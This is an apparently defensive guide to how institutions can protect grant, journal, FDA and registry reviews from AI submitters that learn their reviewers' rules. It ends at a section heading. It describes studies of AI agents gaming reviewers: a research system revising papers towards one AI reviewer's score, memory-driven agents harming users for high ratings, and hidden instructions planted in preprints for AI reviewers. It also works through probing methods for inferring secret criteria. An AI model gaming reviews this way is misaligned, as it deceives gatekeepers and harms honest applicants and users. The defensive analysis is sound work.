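# How Institutions Can Defend Approval Processes Against AI Submitters That Learn to Predict Their Reviewers

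## What an approval gate is and how a submitter learns to predict its reviewers

An approval gate is a process in which an institution approves or rejects what others submit to it. Examples include grant review, patent examination, journal peer review, drug approval, app store review and software code review. The gatekeeper is the institution that runs the gate and sets its rules. A reviewer, usually a person but sometimes software, judges each submission. The submitter prepares and files it. Increasingly, the submitter is an AI system acting on behalf of an operator, the person or organisation that can answer for what the system does.

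Approval gates exist because gatekeepers care about things they can't easily observe. A funder wants research that will turn out to be true. A regulator wants a drug that works in patients who haven't taken it yet. The reviewer has only a document and a few hours, so they rely on signs such as plausible statistics, knowledge of earlier work and competent prose. A sign is useful as long as it is easier to produce for applicants who have the quality it is meant to indicate than for those who don't, and that can change. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources on AI in scientific publishing, describes an analysis of 18,787 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in which the link between acceptance and later citations had weakened. One proposed explanation is that polished writing has become easy to produce, so it no longer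 helps reviewers much in sorting papers.

Automated reviewers rely on signs too, possibly more heavily. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, Dycke and Gurevych edited accepted AI papers so that the evidence no longer supported important claims. The automated reviewers they tested gave these papers scores that were not statistically different from those they gave papers with harmless edits.

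### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means changing a submission so that it passes, without improving it in the way the gate exists to test. Suppose a grant panel turns down a clinical trial because 60 patients are too few to detect the expected effect. One applicant improves the trial by bringing in two more hospitals and tripling the number of patients. Another games the review by keeping the 60 patients and raising the assumed effect size, without new evidence, until the calculation shows that 60 are enough.

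Both applicants worked from the same sentence of feedback. The panel named the missing sign, so either applicant could now supply it. The panel could instead give only coarse feedback, meaning an outcome in a few broad categories such as "rejected" or "revise", but then the honest applicant wouldn't find out about the sample size either. Most of the difficulty in defending a gate comes from this tradeoff.

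The two aren't always easy to tell apart. An author who rewrites the discussion of earlier work may be clarifying what is new in the paper or making the same contribution look bigger. Wang and colleagues suggest asking what changed and why the reviewer responded differently, since a higher score alone doesn't show which happened. In an experiment the survey reports, Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of presentation by keeping the scientific evidence in each paper fixed and repeatedly rewriting the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The attack succeeded in 75.1% of cases and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Some of the reviewer's criticisms became milder or disappeared even though the limitations they described hadn't changed.

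### How a rule loses accuracy when applicants respond to it

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success at school, so an admissions office could in theory use it to select students. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can buy books nobody reads, which raises the number without making the child a better student.

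Their model is a game with two moves. The gatekeeper publishes a rule *f* that gives every possible applicant either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features *x* can then change them to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*, for a payoff of *f(y) − c(x, y)*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant whom the rule would reject makes a change exactly when some acceptable *y* costs less than 2. The gatekeeper's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly, judged by their original features *x*.

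In an invented example, people with more than $10,000 in savings repay their loans and other people don't. A lender publishes a cut-off of $10,000. Applicants can pad a bank statement by borrowing from relatives for a week, and each $1,000 of padding is a burden of 0.5 on the scale where acceptance is worth 2. Padding is therefore worthwhile up to just under $4,000, so everyone with more than $6,000 gets a loan. The rule fitted the old data perfectly, but it now also approves people with between $6,000 and $10,000, who won't repay.

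The lender can raise the cut-off to $14,000. The people who can profitably reach it are then exactly those who have more than $10,000, so the rule is accurate again. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of gaming costs that includes this one, a cut-off adjusted for the expected gaming comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy, and a gatekeeper can compute it efficiently from labelled examples. For costs in general, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on 7,076 user tips from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. With simulated spammers adapting to the rule, their approach beat a standard classifier even when the amount of gaming was small and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

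The lender's higher cut-off now rejects an applicant who has $12,000 and refuses to pad the statement. It restores accuracy only if every deserving applicant with less than $14,000 pads their statement too, so the defence harms those who refuse.

The model also doesn't distinguish real improvement from the appearance of it. It treats someone who saves another $4,000 after reading the rule the same as someone who borrows it for a week. It also assumes that applicants know the rule because the gatekeeper publishes it, while real gatekeepers keep much of the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this secrecy is a robust protection, partly because an outsider can often work out a rule from its outcomes. But that requires seeing many outcomes, and most applicants see only one.

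### Repeat players, and what memory adds

Marc Galanter described this imbalance in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which divided the parties in American litigation into repeat players and "one-shotters". A repeat player, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, goes through many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and has the resources to pursue its long-run interest. One-shotters include spouses in divorce cases and victims of car accidents. Galanter treats the two types as ends of a continuum and notes in passing that the same analysis might apply to regulators.

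Repeat players have specialists at hand and low start-up costs for each case, and they get to know the officials. They can accept heavy losses in some cases to get a better result over the series. They can also give up something in one case to influence the rule that will govern many later ones. At an approval gate, the ability to absorb losses matters a great deal because it lets them probe, which means filing submissions mainly to learn from the verdicts where the boundary of acceptance lies. Unlike a one-time applicant, a frequent filer can use what it learns from a rejection in later submissions.

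Galanter called the essay speculative, but *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) notes that studies of US trial courts support it, finding that governments generally do better than businesses and businesses better than individuals. Governments and businesses also have more money than individuals, so this ranking can't show how much of the advantage comes from experience.

An AI submitter with persistent memory, meaning records it keeps from one task and uses in later ones, is a new kind of repeat player. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent acts, records what happened and any feedback, and consults its records before acting again. The agent can also condense individual episodes into general rules. If a user corrects the date format three times, for example, the agent may end up with a single record that this user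 prefers day before month. An agent can likewise condense forty verdicts from a grant panel into a reviewer model, which is a working prediction of what that panel will accept.

Human repeat players forget things and lose experienced staff. An agent can store every verdict with the exact text that received it, and Du sees signs that such stores can grow to hold years of history without a redesign. The agent's recall is still imperfect. Rare details drop out when it repeatedly summarises its own history, and in a large store it is hard to find records that are useful rather than merely similar. Both problems are smaller if the agent keeps its raw records as well as the summaries.

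AI also adds volume and pooling. An AI system can draft and file applications faster than any consultancy could, and one store of past verdicts can serve many clients. An operator who files for 300 applicants can make them look like 300 unrelated one-time applicants while keeping everything learned from their verdicts in one place.

Products on the market don't necessarily work like that. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) built a memory shared by the agents of its Copilot assistant, including one that writes code and one that reviews it. If the reviewing agent notices a naming convention in someone's pull request (a proposed change to the code), the writing agent can follow that convention in its next submission. But memories stay within the repository, the single project where they arose, and in the public preview they expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). The vendor chose these limits,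 and an operator who builds a private store can choose otherwise.

### What AI systems have done so far

GitHub tested this memory at a real approval gate. In a randomised comparison among its users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The gain probably came mostly from better code, since the memories GitHub describes are things like keeping version numbers consistent across files. But GitHub counted merges and not later defects, so the result can't show how much of the gain was real improvement.

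For a system that works directly against a prediction of its reviewer, the clearest case is ScientistTwo, an automated research system from Google. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, gave it 107 research problems taken from papers at leading machine-learning conferences. It proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes a paper, then passes the draft to ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer that scores it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, the system plans extra experiments to answer the criticisms, runs them, revises the paper and asks for a new score. It stops at 8 or when its budget of review rounds runs out. Nam and colleagues also had the papers scored by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that played no part in the revisions. For 49 of the papers they report the scores round by round:

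| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer: average score | ScholarPeer: accepted | Stanford reviewer: average score | Stanford reviewer: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 23 of 49 | 5.6 | 24 of 49 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 39 of 49 | 5.8 | 36 of 49 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 46 of 49 | 5.7 | 34 of 49 |

Nam and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains carry over to other reviewers, and for the first round that seems fair. The outside reviewer accepted twelve more papers, and the system had actually run additional experiments. In the second round, the average score from ScholarPeer, the reviewer the system was revising for, rose by another 0.7, while the outside reviewer's average fell by 0.1. A difference of two accepted papers is well within noise, so there's no reason to think that the papers got worse, but only ScholarPeer scored them higher.

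Both reviewers here are software, and no real conference took part. ScientistTwo could also query its reviewer directly. A submitter at a real gate would have a harder task, because it would first have to learn to predict its reviewers from past verdicts.

The ScientistTwo loop is deliberate, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when nobody plans such a loop. Its 40 test cases, drawn from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each gave an agent a memory of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. In the medical scenario, for example, one agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the memory,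 the rate of such behavior was zero for every model.

Shao and colleagues also ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then deteriorated abruptly. They found the cause in the logs, which recorded a single interaction between rounds 50 and 60 in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Telling agents to treat memories only as reference material and to decide independently reduced the average rate of bad behaviour in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

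Those cases contained the tempting pattern by design, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. A customer's rating is also cruder than a reviewer's verdict. The same mechanism still applies to reviewers. An agent that remembers what won approval can drift towards gaming the review without any instruction from its operator, who may not know it is happening.

There is much less evidence from real gates. Wang and colleagues report that a July 2025 audit found 18 public preprints with concealed instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable treatment, so people do try to manipulate reviewers, if crudely. Their survey, whose main search ran to July 2026, found limited evidence that manipulation changes the official decisions of journals and conferences. Memory raises approval at a real gate, and in simulation agents optimise against a reviewer and drift towards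 whatever earned good ratings, but there is no documented case of an AI submitter that learned to predict a real institution's reviewers over many filings and then gamed them. Such a case would also be hard to notice, because to the gatekeeper it would look like an applicant who keeps getting better.

### An example registry

As an example, an imaginary registry receives 10,000 submissions a year and employs 20 reviewers, so each reviewer handles 500 if the work is spread evenly. Four of the 20 are lenient and pass submissions that their colleagues would reject. The registry also has 2,000 staff hours a year for deep audits, which check the facts behind a submission far more thoroughly than ordinary review does. Each deep audit takes 10 hours, so the registry can do 200 a year, an audit rate of 2%.

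If the registry assigns reviewers and audits at random, each submission has a one-in-five chance of a lenient reviewer and a one-in-fifty chance of a deep audit. Someone who applies once sees one verdict. An operator who files 500 submissions a year through linked accounts, which look separate but belong to the same operator, can expect about 100 verdicts from lenient reviewers, 400 from strict ones and 10 deep audits. The operator can store all these results in one memory. Across the registry, ordinary review alone decides 9,800 submissions a year.

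## Estimate how much your decisions reveal

Before choosing a defence, a gatekeeper needs a rough estimate of how much its verdicts already reveal. This is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, so each bit halves the number of possibilities. The gatekeeper has to estimate how many bits a submitter needs to predict the reviewers, and how many bits the institution gives out, counting everyone who sees its verdicts. It is easiest to start with gates much simpler than any real one.

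### A bare yes or no

Suppose a gate scores submissions from 1 to 100 and approves everything at or above a fixed, secret pass mark. Submitters are told only "approved" or "rejected". A submitter that can aim for a specific score can find the mark by halving the range of possible marks each time. Say the mark is 68. A submission scoring 50 fails, so the mark is between 51 and 100. One scoring 75 passes, which narrows the range to 51 to 75. Five more, scoring 63, 69, 66, 68 and 67, leave only 68. Seven verdicts are always enough, because seven yes-or-no answers have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations and there are only 100 possible marks. Exact scores would reveal more, so the Ladder method reports a new score only when it clearly beats the submitter's previous best.

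A verdict carries a full bit only if it could equally well have gone either way. In general it carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where *p* is the probability of approval. At a gate that approves 10% of submissions, the average applicant's verdict carries about 0.47 bits, since the applicant expected a rejection anyway. It would be a mistake to use that figure for the estimate, though. A submitter that is probing picks filings whose outcome it can't predict, and so it can get close to a full bit per verdict even at a very strict gate.

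### An itemised rejection

Now suppose there are 12 requirements and a submission fails 3 of them, but the submitter doesn't know which. There are 220 ways to choose 3 requirements out of 12. An itemised rejection identifies the right combination immediately. With bare verdicts, the submitter has to fix some parts, leave the others alone and file again. The new verdict shows only whether there is at least one fault among the parts it left alone.

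Mathematicians call this problem group testing. It goes back to the 1940s, when Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many US Army recruits and testing the mixture for syphilis, since one negative result would clear the whole group. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019), a survey of the field, gives a counting argument for the number of tests needed. *T* yes-or-no answers have at most 2ᵀ combinations, and each of the 220 possibilities must lead to a different combination. Seven verdicts allow only 128, so the submitter needs at least 8. It never needs more than 11, because it can leave one requirement unfixed at a time and infer the twelfth. With fewer than 8, it has to guess. By the same argument, its chance of naming the right three is at most 58% after seven verdicts and 15% after five.

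An applicant that can meet all 12 requirements will do so and be approved on its second filing. The search is more useful to a submitter that wants to know which requirements it can neglect. Suppose the gatekeeper publishes 12 requirements but its reviewers check only three. A filing that skips several requirements then fails if it skips at least one of those three, so the arithmetic is the same. After 8 to 11 verdicts, the submitter can work out which nine requirements it can ignore in every later filing. That is about 2% of the 500 submissions that the operator in the registry example files each year. A small company with one product may never make eight filings.

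### Errors as a defence

Unreliable verdicts slow the submitter's learning, but less than a gatekeeper might hope. If each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) shows that finding one of *n* possibilities from answers with such errors takes about log₂ *n* / (1 − H(p)) queries, where *p* is now the error rate, plus smaller terms that depend on how sure the searcher wants to be. Learning therefore takes about 1.9 times as many filings with 10% errors as with none.

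For the secret pass mark, this means roughly 13 filings instead of 7, plus some more to be certain. Even the crude method of filing five times at each of the seven steps and going with the majority result gives a submitter about a 94% chance of finding the mark in 35 filings.

The cost to everyone else is much larger. The example registry decides 10,000 submissions a year, so a 10% error rate means 1,000 wrong decisions:

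| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Bits per verdict | Filings needed, relative to no errors | Wrong decisions a year at the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 times | 500 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 times | 2,000 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times | 3,000 |

Adding errors on purpose slows the submitter too little to justify the harm to other applicants. With a 10% error rate, the operator with 500 filings a year needs six extra filings, which is less than a week's work because it already sends in about ten a week. To slow the submitter down tenfold, the registry would have to get nearly a third of its decisions wrong. Someone who applies once and is wrongly rejected has no further filings to average out the error.

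Many gates already have error rates this high by accident. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) compares two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers in 2014 and on 23.0% of 882 papers in 2021. Huang uses public review scores to estimate a similar disagreement rate, 20–25%, for ICLR between 2017 and 2025. If each committee makes independent random errors around a correct verdict, 23% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 13%, or 0.44 bits per verdict. At that rate, peer review misjudges many papers, yet a submitter needs only 2.3 times as many filings to learn as much as it would from error-free verdicts.

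That calculation assumes errors are spread evenly, but in practice they probably cluster on borderline submissions. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies this kind of search, where the chance of a "yes" is slightly below a certain probability on one side of the line and slightly above it on the other. If submissions just below the line pass 40% of the time and those just above it pass 60% of the time, each verdict carries only 0.03 bits, and locating the exact line takes about 34 times as many filings as it would without errors. But a submitter rarely needs the exact line and can instead aim a few points above it, where approval is likely and the verdicts are clearer.

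Automated review may remove some of this noise. In *APRES* (2026), a study of AI systems that revise and evaluate papers, committees of language models agreed with each other more often than the human committees at NeurIPS had. An institution that switches to such reviewers treats applicants more consistently, but each decision also reveals more about how the reviewers judge submissions.

### Why real gates take longer to learn

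Real gates rarely depend on a single number. If a rule sets a minimum on each of 20 criteria, and each minimum can take 10 values, there are 10²⁰ possible rules, so identifying the right one takes about 66 bits. That still looks small next to 500 filings a year. The submitter's bigger obstacle is that it has no list of possible rules to work through.

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) measured how much this matters by having small language models identify one of 40 cities with yes-or-no questions, which takes 5.3 bits of information. When the models could see which cities were still possible, most gained between 0.6 and 0.8 bits per question. When they had to keep track of the possibilities themselves, they gained about 0.4 bits or less, and two of the models run without step-by-step reasoning found the city in at most a tenth of their games.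 A submitter in a real approval process is in the harder position, because it has to imagine what the reviewers might care about. It also can't aim a submission at exactly 63 points, because it doesn't know how they will score it.

Relying on this inefficiency would be risky, because the models were small and worked without help. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), weak models overtook much stronger ones once they had a Bayesian procedure to choose their questions. The procedure tracks how likely each possibility is and looks for the question that will narrow them down most. An operator can add the same kind of software to an AI submitter, so it is safer to assume that the submitter learns nearly as fast as is mathematically possible.

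Reviewers also differ from one another, so a submitter has several rules to learn, and those rules change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and the last tenth of their reviews. The rise was more closely related to each reviewer's own experience than to the date, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. This kind of change makes a submitter's old records inaccurate but doesn't hurt the submitter, because a submission good enough for last year's stricter reviewer will usually satisfy today's more lenient one. Old records hurt the submitter only if reviewers get stricter or start looking at different things.

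Filing also takes time and money. A grant application can take weeks to write and months to judge. If each decision takes six months, seven filings in a row take three and a half years. A large operator can finish in one year by filing in parallel. Nine simultaneous filings at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 narrow the pass mark to ten values, and nine more identify it, for a total of 18 filings instead of 7. Slow decisions therefore hold back small submitters more than large ones. A gatekeeper should record its turnaround time and the price of a filing next to the number of bits.

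### Other people's verdicts

The count so far includes only verdicts on the submitter's own filings. It understates how much your decisions reveal, often badly, because submitters can also learn from decisions on other people's filings. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) describe a German example in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. The credit-scoring company SCHUFA keeps its formula secret, so a campaign called OpenSCHUFA asked the public to donate their data and tried to reconstruct the formula from it.

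A submitter usually learns less from a decision on someone else's submission than from one on a well-chosen filing of its own. It would need roughly 200 published decisions at random scores to find the secret pass mark to within about a point, but only 7 filings at scores it chose. However, the registry makes 10,000 decisions a year. If it publishes them with the submissions, anyone can learn from them without paying a fee, waiting for a reviewer or leaving a trace in the registry's records.

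Some academic conferences publish rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so outsiders can train a model to predict their decisions. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) did this with anonymised ICLR papers and their final decisions. On a test set split evenly between accepted and rejected papers, where guessing would be right half the time, the model was right 68% of the time. Konan and colleagues estimate that the best possible accuracy is roughly 80%, because the decisions are partly random, so the model got about 60% of the way from guessing to that limit. A version given images of the pages did better than one given only the text, which suggests that it uses figures and layout as well as the argument.

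The 68% may overstate the risk, for two reasons. First, the best general-purpose model was only 2.7 percentage points behind without any special training, so the archive may have added little to what a capable model can already judge, though general-purpose models have probably read much of the archive too. Second, accuracy was close to chance on papers with middling ratings, where gaming would matter most. However, the trained model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, so a submitter with many drafts could use such a model to file only those it predicts with high confidence will do well.

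A gatekeeper can run the same test on itself by training a model on public outcomes, using it to predict the most recent decisions, and comparing its accuracy with that of guessing. It is more worrying if a model given only surface features, such as length, layout and stock phrases, does nearly as well as one given the whole submission than if a model is simply accurate. High accuracy alone doesn't mean that the process is easy to game, because a model that can identify good work will also predict approvals.

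Archives that include reviews also reveal the reasons for decisions. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and authors' replies from the conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML through the official interface of OpenReview, the site that hosts them. They trained one agent on these pairs to write reviews and another to answer them. Their aim was to improve peer review, but an operator could use the same material to test a submission on simulated reviewers before filing it.

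Some information gets out by accident. Internal scoring guidelines can leak, and then the submitter doesn't need to infer the rule from verdicts. In November 2025 someone exploited a fault in OpenReview to collect the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of that year's total. According to ICLR's later retrospective, the fault began three weeks before the collection. ICLR said outsiders then used the names to harass reviewers and offer them bribes. Names also help with prediction, because a submitter can sort past verdicts by reviewer and model each reviewer separately. ICLR had the known public copies taken down within days, but that doesn't remove private copies.

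The last multiplier is pooled memory. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could draw only on their own user's history with agents that could also draw on other users' experience. In a web-navigation test, pooling raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. It helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own, as would be the case for a new client at an approval gate. None of the tasks involved persuading a reviewer, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

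The design of their system matters more here than the numbers. It shares general procedures and keeps each user's personal preferences private. A filing service could likewise promise its clients confidentiality while passing on everything it learns about reviewers from their verdicts. The estimate should therefore count verdicts per memory instead of per account, because 300 clients who file once each can add as many as 300 bits to one memory, and more if the rejections are itemised.

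### An inventory of channels

The practical first step is a list of every way in which outcomes leave the institution. For most gates it will look something like this:

| Channel | Who sees it | How fast | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision letter | The applicant, and any consultant or AI system that files for them | Same day | Anything from a bare verdict to itemised reasons |
| Calls, meetings and advice before filing | The applicant and its advisers | Before the decision | Often more than the letter |
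| Applicant's own announcement | Everyone | Days | Whatever the applicant chooses to disclose |
| Public register of decisions | Everyone | Days to months | Verdicts, sometimes with reasons |
| Open archive of submissions and reviews | Everyone, including people who train models | During review or soon after it | Full texts, scores and replies |
| Appeals and information requests | The parties, and often the public | Months to years | Sometimes the whole file |
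| Reviewer guidelines and training material | Reviewers, and others after a leak | At once | The criteria themselves |
| Software faults | Whoever finds them | Until someone notices | Possibly reviewers' names |
| Memory of a filing service | The service's AI system, on behalf of all its clients | As soon as one client hears | Everything that any client received |

The entries need dates because they can change quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long treated its rejection letters for new drugs as confidential and let companies choose what to disclose. *An Incomplete Response*, a 2026 column in Life Science Leader, cites an analysis of 61 such letters by FDA researchers. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the companies' press releases reflected 93 of them, about 14%, so competitors who relied on the press releases missed most of the agency's objections.

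That changed in July 2025, when the FDA published 200 letters. In September it released another 89 and announced that it would publish future letters promptly after sending them. It suspended the practice in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and then posted 14 more letters in July. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that one of those appeared on the same day its recipient announced the rejection. By 12 November the agency seemed to have paused publication again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. A pause keeps new letters out of submitters' records, but anyone who copied the roughly 300 earlier ones still has them.

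## Decide what a rejection says and check what the law requires

The decision letter is the channel that a gatekeeper can change most easily, and it can be anything from a single word to several pages of criticism. Suppose the example registry checks 12 requirements and also gives every submission a score from 1 to 100. It could then send any of these letters:

| Type of letter | Example | Most it can reveal |
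|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Rejected" | 1 bit |
| Broad category | "Rejected", as opposed to "revise" or "approved" | 1.6 bits |
| Band | "Your score was in the 60s" | 3.3 bits |
| Score | "Your score was 64" | 6.6 bits |
| Itemised reasons | "Requirements 3, 7 and 11 are not met" | 12 bits |
| Full critique | The reviewers' written reports | No fixed limit |

The amount of information in a rejection is a poor guide to who benefits from it. A score of 64 doesn't help an honest applicant work out what to fix. It is much more useful to someone who files often, because they can rewrite the introduction, file again and see whether the score rises. Reasons help both, but an applicant with only one more attempt needs them more than one who can find the faults by trial and error. A registry that wants to disclose less in its letters should therefore usually remove the exact score first.

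### Exact scores and the Ladder method

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much damage exact scores can do in machine-learning competitions, where the effect is easy to measure. The host publishes a set of test cases, such as photographs to classify, and keeps the right answers secret. Contestants submit lists of answers as often as the rules allow, and a public leaderboard displays each list's score. Kaggle, a popular host, calculates the public score from some of the test cases and the final ranking from the rest.

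A contestant can climb this leaderboard without knowing anything about photographs. Say the public score depends on 4,000 secret yes-or-no answers, and the contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. By luck, some lists score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The contestant discards those below 50% and takes the majority answer among the rest for each photograph. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined list should score about 61% on the leaderboard, but it still gets only half right on photographs that don't count towards the public score.

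Blum and Hardt simulated this attack and found that Kaggle's method badly overstated the quality of the final entry. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where *k* is the number of entries and *n* the number of secret answers, so four times as many entries produce about twice the inflation. Rounding the scores doesn't reliably prevent this. Their proof still holds when the host rounds to about 1.6 percentage points, because the contestant only needs to know which lists got more than half the answers right.

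Under the Ladder method, contestants see a new score only if an entry beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a contestant's best score is 70%. An entry that scores 62% or 70.4% leaves the display at 70%, but one that scores 71.3% changes it to 71%. Someone who sends in random lists now gets the same reply almost every time and can't tell the lucky lists from the unlucky ones.

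The guarantee rests on a counting argument. A score can rise by a full percentage point only about 100 times, however often the contestant enters, so the replies can't contain much information. By Blum and Hardt's formula, 1,000 entries reveal at most about 1,900 bits with a one-point margin, and 10,000 entries at most about 2,240. With exact scores on 4,000 answers, the limits are about 12,000 and 120,000 bits. Blum and Hardt also prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed score very probably stays within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true quality of the contestant's best entry. The result holds for any number of entries, however cleverly the contestant chooses them. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later reduced the error from a rate of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness to the method.

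To see how much the method would hurt honest contestants, Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams. The rankings barely changed. In the public top ten, only places five to seven changed order, and the differences among them were too small to be statistically meaningful. The competition had little overfitting, so the test couldn't show much benefit either.

An approval gate can't simply copy the method, because the simplest version assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of secret data the host needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an operator with 300 linked accounts would make the host need 300 times as much. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that doesn't depend on accounts. It compares each entry, whoever submitted it,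 with the current holder of each place on the leaderboard.

The Ladder also protects only the accuracy of a measurement. It stops contestants from exploiting luck in a finite test, but if reviewers consistently reward something irrelevant, such as polished prose, a more polished submission will clearly beat the previous one and earn a new score. A registry can still borrow the rule for resubmissions and report a new score only if it is clearly higher than the last one. Reviewers disagree so often that small differences are mostly noise, so honest applicants lose little by not seeing them.

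### When to send the letter

Releasing decisions in batches also gives an operator fewer chances to learn from them. If the registry answers each filing immediately, an operator with 500 filings a year can use every verdict to prepare the next submission, which gives it up to 500 rounds of learning. If the registry instead releases its decisions four times a year, the operator gets only four rounds. It can still try many variants within a round, but it can't react to the results until the next release.

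Blum and Hardt cite an earlier algorithm that gives this some mathematical support. Its error grows with the square root of the number of rounds in which a contestant can react to previous scores. By that formula, going from 500 rounds to 4 cuts the error by a factor of about 11. The drawback is that a small company waits up to three months to hear that its form lacked a signature. A sensible exception would be to report missing documents at once and hold back only the judgements of quality.

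The registry can also pool its reasons for rejection. Each rejected applicant gets a short letter, and every quarter the registry publishes a list of common faults, for example that 40% of rejections were for missing safety data. *Reviewing with LLMs*, the Rust Project's guide for people who review contributions to the programming language Rust, similarly recommends that reviewers who keep suggesting the same fixes should consider adding them to the public developer guide. Pooled reasons help people who haven't filed yet, and a submitter can't match them to a particular application. But some applicants won't recognise their own fault in the list.

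### The NIH proposal

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major public funder of medical research, is considering a move from exact scores to categories. At least three reviewers now write a critique of each grant application and give it preliminary scores from 1 to 9. The panel then normally discusses about the top half, and all its members vote on a final score for each. NIH averages the votes and, for many grants, converts the average into a percentile.

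NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (August 2026) proposes replacing the average and the percentile with three categories: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. Panels would still vote and NIH would still calculate the averages, but it would not share them with anyone, even its own programme staff and advisory councils. Applicants would still receive the written critiques and the individual reviewers' scores on each criterion.

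NIH's main stated aim is to fit a November 2025 funding strategy that asks its institutes to weigh reviews alongside their own priorities instead of relying on cut-off scores. The notice also describes scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* adds that the categories are large so that they don't become new cut-offs. NIH doesn't list gaming among its reasons.

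The proposal would be a weak defence against a submitter that learns. A category carries 1.5 bits of information for an average application, while a whole-number percentile for the top half carries about 3.8. A submitter would find it harder to tell whether a small revision had worked, because it could no longer see an improvement from the 45th to the 30th percentile. But the submitter would still get the critiques, which are the best source on what reviewers want.

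Honest applicants would lose information they use. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, points out that "competitive" could describe both an application that just missed funding and one that needs a fundamental redesign. Marcum also expects programme staff to build their own unofficial rankings from the critiques. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) warned that researchers would resubmit unnecessarily and abandon good projects. AIBS (2026), an association for the biological sciences, also opposed the change. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, asked NIH to report categories alongside the scores and to keep an auditable record of review outcomes.

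Comments closed on 13 October 2026, and NIH doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a biomedical researcher, argues that funding in 2026 may already have worked much as the proposal intends. NIH had previously funded virtually every application with a percentile of about 9 or better, but that cutoff had fallen to 4, and many applications with single-digit percentiles got nothing. A score that no longer predicts funding is less useful to everyone, including a submitter trying to learn from it.

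A high volume of submissions can also lead an institution to give less feedback, whether or not it is worried about gaming, because detailed feedback takes up reviewers' time. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round, even before the small-business deadlines, against a previous record of 33,640. Most panels will discuss only 30–35% of their applications, and applicants will get a few bullet points instead of paragraphs summarising the discussion.

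### Rejecting without a debate

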